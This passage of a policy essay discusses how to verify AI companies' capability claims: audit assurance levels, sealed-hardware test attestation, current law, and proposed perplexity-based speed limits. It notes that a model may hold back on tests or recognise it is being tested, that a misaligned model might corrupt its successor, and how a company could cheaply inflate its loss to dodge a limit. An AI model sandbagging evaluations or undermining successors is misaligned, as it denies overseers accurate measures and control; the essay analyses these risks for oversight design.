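| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
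| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since the team could use internal tools and looked at how the company does its research. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they examine selected models and training runs in depth, but a six-week look at a few chosen tests does not cover the whole company. No existing method can rule out deliberate deception, so every outside check still depends on the company being basically honest.

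Brundage and colleagues also found the reporting of audits weak. Companies usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The material they publish seldom gives the exact test conditions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. The autumn agreements are a real improvement, because Transluce and Apollo Research both published their main restrictions before they had found anything. Readers can therefore check the eventual reports against those restrictions.

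Under their proposal, an audit report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. It would also list the assumptions behind its findings and would expire when any of them stopped being true. For example, a company that changed its model in March could not keep citing a February audit. They would also like a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that applies government-approved standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

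Several of the paper's 48 listed authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing, but these are also the people who have done most of it. A bigger limitation for checking capability claims is that the proposal is about safety and security. Its levels could easily be applied to capability claims, but none of the assignments Anthropic and OpenAI have announced involves checking a headline score or a mathematical discovery. METR's study of automated research comes closest.

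### Tests in sealed hardware

Checking results is hard largely because companies won't hand over their models and testers don't want to hand over their questions. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation have had to send their questions to the companies' servers and trust a promise not to keep them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a computing environment that neither side can look into.

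They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed compartment inside a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read what is in there. A test would go as follows:

1. The compartment starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. The company and the tester check that signature. The company then sends in its model and the tester its questions, each encrypted so that only the compartment can open them.
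3. The compartment runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a certificate that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions, and the compartment publishes it in a public log.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Customers could later check that the model they are using has the same fingerprint as the one that was tested. This check would have immediately exposed the switch between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, without relying on people to notice the emoticons.

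Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud and gave a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The system was slow, and the model had to be compressed and run on ordinary processors. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

| | Sealed compartment | Same processors, unsealed | Graphics chip |
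|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the overhead at 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but the second figure compares the unsealed processors with the graphics chip. By the prices in the table, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model would need more than six days to use Epoch AI's full allowance of a million tokens on one FrontierMath problem, and the leading models are far larger than the one tested.

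Newer graphics chips also have sealed compartments, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. But a large model needs several of these chips, and in 2025 a compartment could not span more than one. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack these compartments before.

A signed score would establish which model took the test, which questions it answered and whether anyone interfered during the run. It would not correct flaws in the test itself, so a signed 80% on SWE-Bench Pro would still be based partly on the broken tasks. Because only the overall score leaves the compartment, nobody could read the transcripts to see whether the model had taken a shortcut. A tester could write software that also releases a few sample transcripts, but that would reveal those questions.

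#### Why cloud companies don't sign results yet

*Beyond Training* examined three vendors' evaluation services in 2026 and found that none signs its results, although parts of the technology are already on sale. It also rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that 15 have some commercial basis today. It warns that a product on the market may not withstand a dishonest operator, who might lie about which model is running or tamper with the proof. It judged none of the 20 adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

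The technical limits explain part of the delay, since a service that could sign results only for small models would be of little use to the companies that make milestone claims. Weak demand probably explains the rest. The legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews, including the European Union's, apply to the computing power used to train a model, and none imposes duties on how a company runs the model afterwards. A cloud vendor that signed evaluation results would take on extra cost, and some liability if the seal failed, for a certificate that no regulator yet asks for.

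## What policymakers should require before relying on a claim

No regulator yet asks for signed test results, and governments would waste money by demanding them for every record a company announces. How much checking a claim needs depends on its use. If a finance ministry raises its forecast of how fast AI will change the job market because of an inflated score, it can easily correct the forecast next quarter. A health service that picks a diagnostic system because of a vendor's score may have to keep using it for years. Mistakes can do the most harm where a score determines whether a law applies, because a dangerous model could escape the rules or a harmless one could face unnecessary restrictions.

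Forecasters can tolerate an error in one claim because they draw on many. A buyer gets a single product, so it has to know whether that product earned the score and whether the test resembled the buyer's own work. Governments can set such conditions for suppliers without passing a law. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an executive order and later US purchasing rules made a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, a standard requirement for software suppliers. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline for generative AI, which binds only companies that sell to the government, requires a check before release and another after any major update to the model.

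### When a company gains from a low score

High scores bring companies good publicity, but a company gains from a low score if a high one would bring restrictions. The European Union's AI Act already creates an incentive to score low. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and poor test results would support that argument.

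A company can honestly report a poor result because it tested the model with a plain setup and a small budget. Even an accurate score can be far below what a model is capable of, as Claude Opus 5's verified result on ARC-AGI-3 was.

Selection works in reverse too. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above a legal threshold, so that chance alone would put about 16% of its test results below the line. If the company runs five independent tests and submits only the lowest, the chance that the submitted score falls below the line is

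$$1-0.84^5 \approx 0.58$$

or 58%. The model itself may also hold back. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test, among the reasons why testing only the final version is not enough.

Regulators can consider a company's incentives when deciding which self-reported results to accept. If a company reports that its own model has crossed a threshold for legal duties, the regulator can usually apply those duties at once, since the company has little reason to invent that result. The regulator should check a report that the model falls just short. A buyer should check the strengths that a vendor claims but can believe the weaknesses it admits.

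### What the law requires now

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to help, and fine companies that break the rules. But companies are responsible for the routine tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that even the EU's rules do not require third-party evaluation.

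Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders, whom they choose themselves, evaluate models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they searched and found no suitable evaluator.

#### The United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. With each new model, large developers must publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess those risks, but a company can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

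There is no general federal law on testing AI models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The government's classified hacking test comes closest to providing a score with legal effect.

None of these laws imposes a duty when a model sets a record in mathematics or coding. The main EU and Californian thresholds are based on the computation used in training, which is practical because nobody has to agree on test questions or graders. But computation is an imperfect guide to ability, because companies keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

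#### Misleading claims

US consumer law bans deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. Securities law bans false statements to investors about matters important enough to affect their decisions. Publishing an invented score could break either law. Publishing a true score but omitting a detail, such as the number of attempts, is harder to prosecute, because whoever brings the case has to show that the omission misled people and that it mattered. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would rarely cover a claim about an Olympiad.

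These rules mostly work after a company has announced a result. They give the company some reason to keep good records, but policymakers don't get a checked result on the day of the announcement.

#### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues catalogued the rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, counting the EU as one. They left out the United States and China. Sixteen had provisions on evaluating AI. The 136 provisions included guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed.

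| Feature | Provisions out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Record self-assessment | 90 |
| Admit an independent third party | 30 |
| Give the job to a national authority | 30 |
| Sit in binding law | 6 |

The categories overlap because some provisions let a company choose between assessing itself and hiring an outsider, so the table doesn't show that 30 provisions *require* an outside check. Provisions for independent assessment usually come from banking or data-protection rules and apply when a product needs a certificate, not while a company is developing a model.

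Two of the six binding provisions, Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 30 of South Korea's, impose a duty on the company that built the model. The study's abstract omits the South Korean provision and states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

Most provisions also name a kind of test without setting a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure, so a company could satisfy many of them with an easy test of its own choosing. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

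### Proposals that would make scores matter more

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation by Congress: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

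Someone would have to decide which models are "much stronger". A company that had just told customers about a huge improvement would then have a reason to tell its regulator that the improvement was modest. If the regulator relied only on the company's own tests, the limit would be close to voluntary.

Amodei would also let states go beyond the federal rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with those rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability would help with checking, since a company that expects to defend itself in court has to consider how its test records would look there. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic.

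#### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a number on which to base such limits. The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came $i$-th in a text of $N$ tokens, its log-perplexity is

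$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Researchers also call $L$ the pretraining loss. Lower values mean better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that prediction is the main source of a model's intelligence, and that companies should use perplexity, a measure of prediction, to compare models and inform shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and would not cross one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read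 a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the general idea. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Pachocki published figures for 13 models, measured on data from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held back from training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a company would cross the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 in

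$$\frac{0.02}{0.156} \approx 0.13 \text{ years}$$

or about seven weeks. An error of 0.02 in the measurement could therefore make a limit take effect seven weeks early or late.

Measuring that precisely may be difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change.

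Tokens cause an even bigger problem when comparing models from different companies. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, and its negative logarithm is 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70. If the other company's software splits it into 1,400, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.50, even though both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI's defenders replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right, since one can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, but both companies would also have to use the same text.

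#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he also praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

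Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined ability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

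His second objection is that companies could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as capable. A simple example shows how little it would take. Let a company mix 2% of random guessing into its model's predictions:

$$p' = 0.98\,p + 0.02\,u$$

where $p$ is the model's original probability for a token and $u$ is the tiny probability that an equal guess among all tokens would give it. For most tokens the loss rises by about $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$, worth seven weeks at the current pace. The order of the model's preferences doesn't change at all, so its first choice is always the same as before. An inspector could easily find this particular trick in the software, but a change buried in months of training would be much harder to spot.

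Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to distort than most measures, but agrees that a company could easily deliberately worsen its own result on a known dataset. This exception is serious because a binding limit gives companies a reason to do that.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unwanted goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. The next model after the limit rose might then be a larger jump than the limit was meant to allow.

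Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would catch much of what loss misses. But the index of overall ability has all the problems of test scores, and 凤凰网科技 describes the index used in his comparison as internal to Anthropic. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, since each would prefer a limit that its rivals reach first.

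#### Who would check the figures

So far the companies have measured themselves. Cotra and Denain worked from OpenAI's published numbers, and there is no sign that anyone outside Anthropic has repeated its measurements.

An outside body could keep a secret collection of recent text and use it to measure the loss per character of each company's model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. It would also confirm that the company went on to develop that same model. This requires access inside the company, since companies almost never sell access to the raw model. Anthropic plans something similar for other figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators are to monitor such figures. But Anthropic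 chooses those evaluators, and a competitor with no such plan could keep reporting whatever it liked.

An honest measurement of a deliberately weakened model would still mislead. The best defence is probably to apply a limit when *any* of several measures reaches its threshold, so that a company would have to distort all of them together. The cost is more false alarms. With four independent measures, each wrong 5% of the time, at least one would go off without cause

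$$1-0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

or 19% of the time. A false alarm should therefore lead to a prompt second test before it leads to a long delay.

### Requirements that rise with the stakes

#### Forecasts and budgets

For background use, it is enough for the company to disclose the test conditions and publish the outputs. At a minimum, a reader needs:

- the exact model, and whether outsiders can use it;
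- the time, computing power, tools, prompts and human help;
- the number of attempts, and how the company chose the one it reported;
- the graders and their marking scheme;
- the answers, or a fair sample where publishing them would spoil the test.

A company can provide all of this on the day of the announcement. If it leaves something out, the claim may still be useful for a narrower purpose. For example, a published proof is useful even when nobody knows how much it cost to produce.

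#### Purchases and other costly decisions

Before spending heavily based on a claim, a government should also require held-out questions, test conditions registered in advance, independent grading and a report of every attempt. Each requirement guards against a problem that has already occurred. For example, OpenAI had most of the answers to FrontierMath when it announced its record score, and Meta could choose which of its many leaderboard scores to publish.

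To register a test, the company would deposit a short plan with the organiser or a public registry before it saw the questions. The plan would specify the model, the setup, the budget, the number of attempts and how the system would select its answer. The registry would publish the plan and the result together, even if the company had abandoned the run. Companies could still rehearse in private, but that does little harm if the real questions are new, because a system that does well on them after practice has the ability the company claims.

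A high Olympiad score might be a reason to shortlist a vendor, but buyers should then test the product on their own work before awarding a contract, with enough questions to support the decision. If a system answers 90% of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With 400 questions, it is about three. The contract should require the supplier to deliver the version that was tested. It should also require a new test after a major update, as Japan's guideline does.

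#### Legal duties

If a score would start or end a legal duty, an evaluator that the company neither chooses nor pays should repeat the test. A regulator could assign the evaluator, and taxes or a levy on the whole industry could fund the work. The evaluator needs the right to choose the questions, see the records of earlier tests and run the company's internal models.

Companies would gain from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so evaluators should try hard to get high ones. They should test with both the company's best setup and a standard one, and raise the budget until the score stops improving or they reach a limit set in advance. They should use the higher result to judge danger.

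Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. Testing required only before sale would come too late for that, so the law should require testing before a company gives a powerful new model wide internal access.

For a claim about mathematical discovery, the repeat test would consist of new open problems.

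### The 2025 Olympiad claims under these requirements

| Requirement | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts and budgets** | | |
| Conditions disclosed | Partly: no number of attempts or computing budget | Partly: the same gaps, though it disclosed hints |
| Outputs published | Yes | Yes |
| **Costly decisions** | | |
| Held-out questions | Yes, new contest problems | Yes, new contest problems |
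| Conditions registered in advance | No public record | No public record |
| Independent grading | No, the company hired the graders | Yes, IMO coordinators |
| All attempts reported | No | No |
| **Legal duties** | | |
| Repeat test by an independent body | No | No |

In July 2025, either result was good enough to use in a forecast, but not to estimate cost. Google DeepMind's result passed one more check than OpenAI's because it was graded independently, a smaller difference than the word "officially" suggested. Neither claim was enough to justify a purchase, let alone a legal decision, because the models were private and outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

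The most useful improvements would also have been among the easiest to make. Both companies presumably knew how many attempts their systems had made and how much computing power they had used. A registered plan and two extra sentences in each announcement would have filled most of the gaps in the table.

### Cost, delay and the other objections

Repeat tests of leading models are expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,000 at list prices, and a thorough assessment would use many tests. Even ten times that amount would be about $3.6 million per model, similar to what OpenAI spent on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof. Few models would need such an assessment. OpenAI's perplexity figures cover 13 models in about four years, or roughly three a year. University groups and small companies making ordinary claims would only have to disclose how they got their results.

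Delay is a stronger objection, because a few months is a long time in this field and some new models help defend against attacks or speed up medical research. The lowest level causes no delay. For legal triggers, evaluators could work during the 60 to 90 days that Amodei already proposes. A regulator should also have a deadline. If it misses the deadline and there is no sign of danger, limited use of the model should be allowed. Otherwise an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

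Companies will object that the records contain commercial secrets, and sometimes they will be right. METR wrote that some of Anthropic's redactions from its October assessment were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. A public body with legal duties of confidentiality could read the records in full and publish the settings, the score and its conclusion. Companies can also choose to disclose some commercially sensitive information themselves. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. If OpenAI can publish the progress of its pretraining, it can probably publish how many times its model attempted an exam.

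Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the same few organisations already work for several companies. It would help to repeat tests only for results that trigger a legal requirement, and for countries to share results instead of each testing the same model. Wasi and colleagues propose common machine-readable reports on AI systems, mainly covering bias, energy use and the origins of data. A similar format for test conditions would let one institute use another's work. More staff alone won't be enough, because evaluation bodies outside the EU lack authority more than capability, according to Schwab and colleagues. A government could therefore get more from its existing institute by giving it the right to demand access to a model and act on the result.

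David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for rules that smaller rivals may struggle to meet. Wasi and colleagues similarly argue that technical standards can become trade barriers if large companies control them or small ones can't afford to comply. Requirements that rise with the stakes reduce this danger because the expensive ones apply only to the most powerful models. Companies could still tilt the rules in their favor by choosing the measures the rules rely on. They should be free to propose measures, as Pachocki and Kaplan have, but officials with no stake in the outcome should choose among them and publish their reasons.
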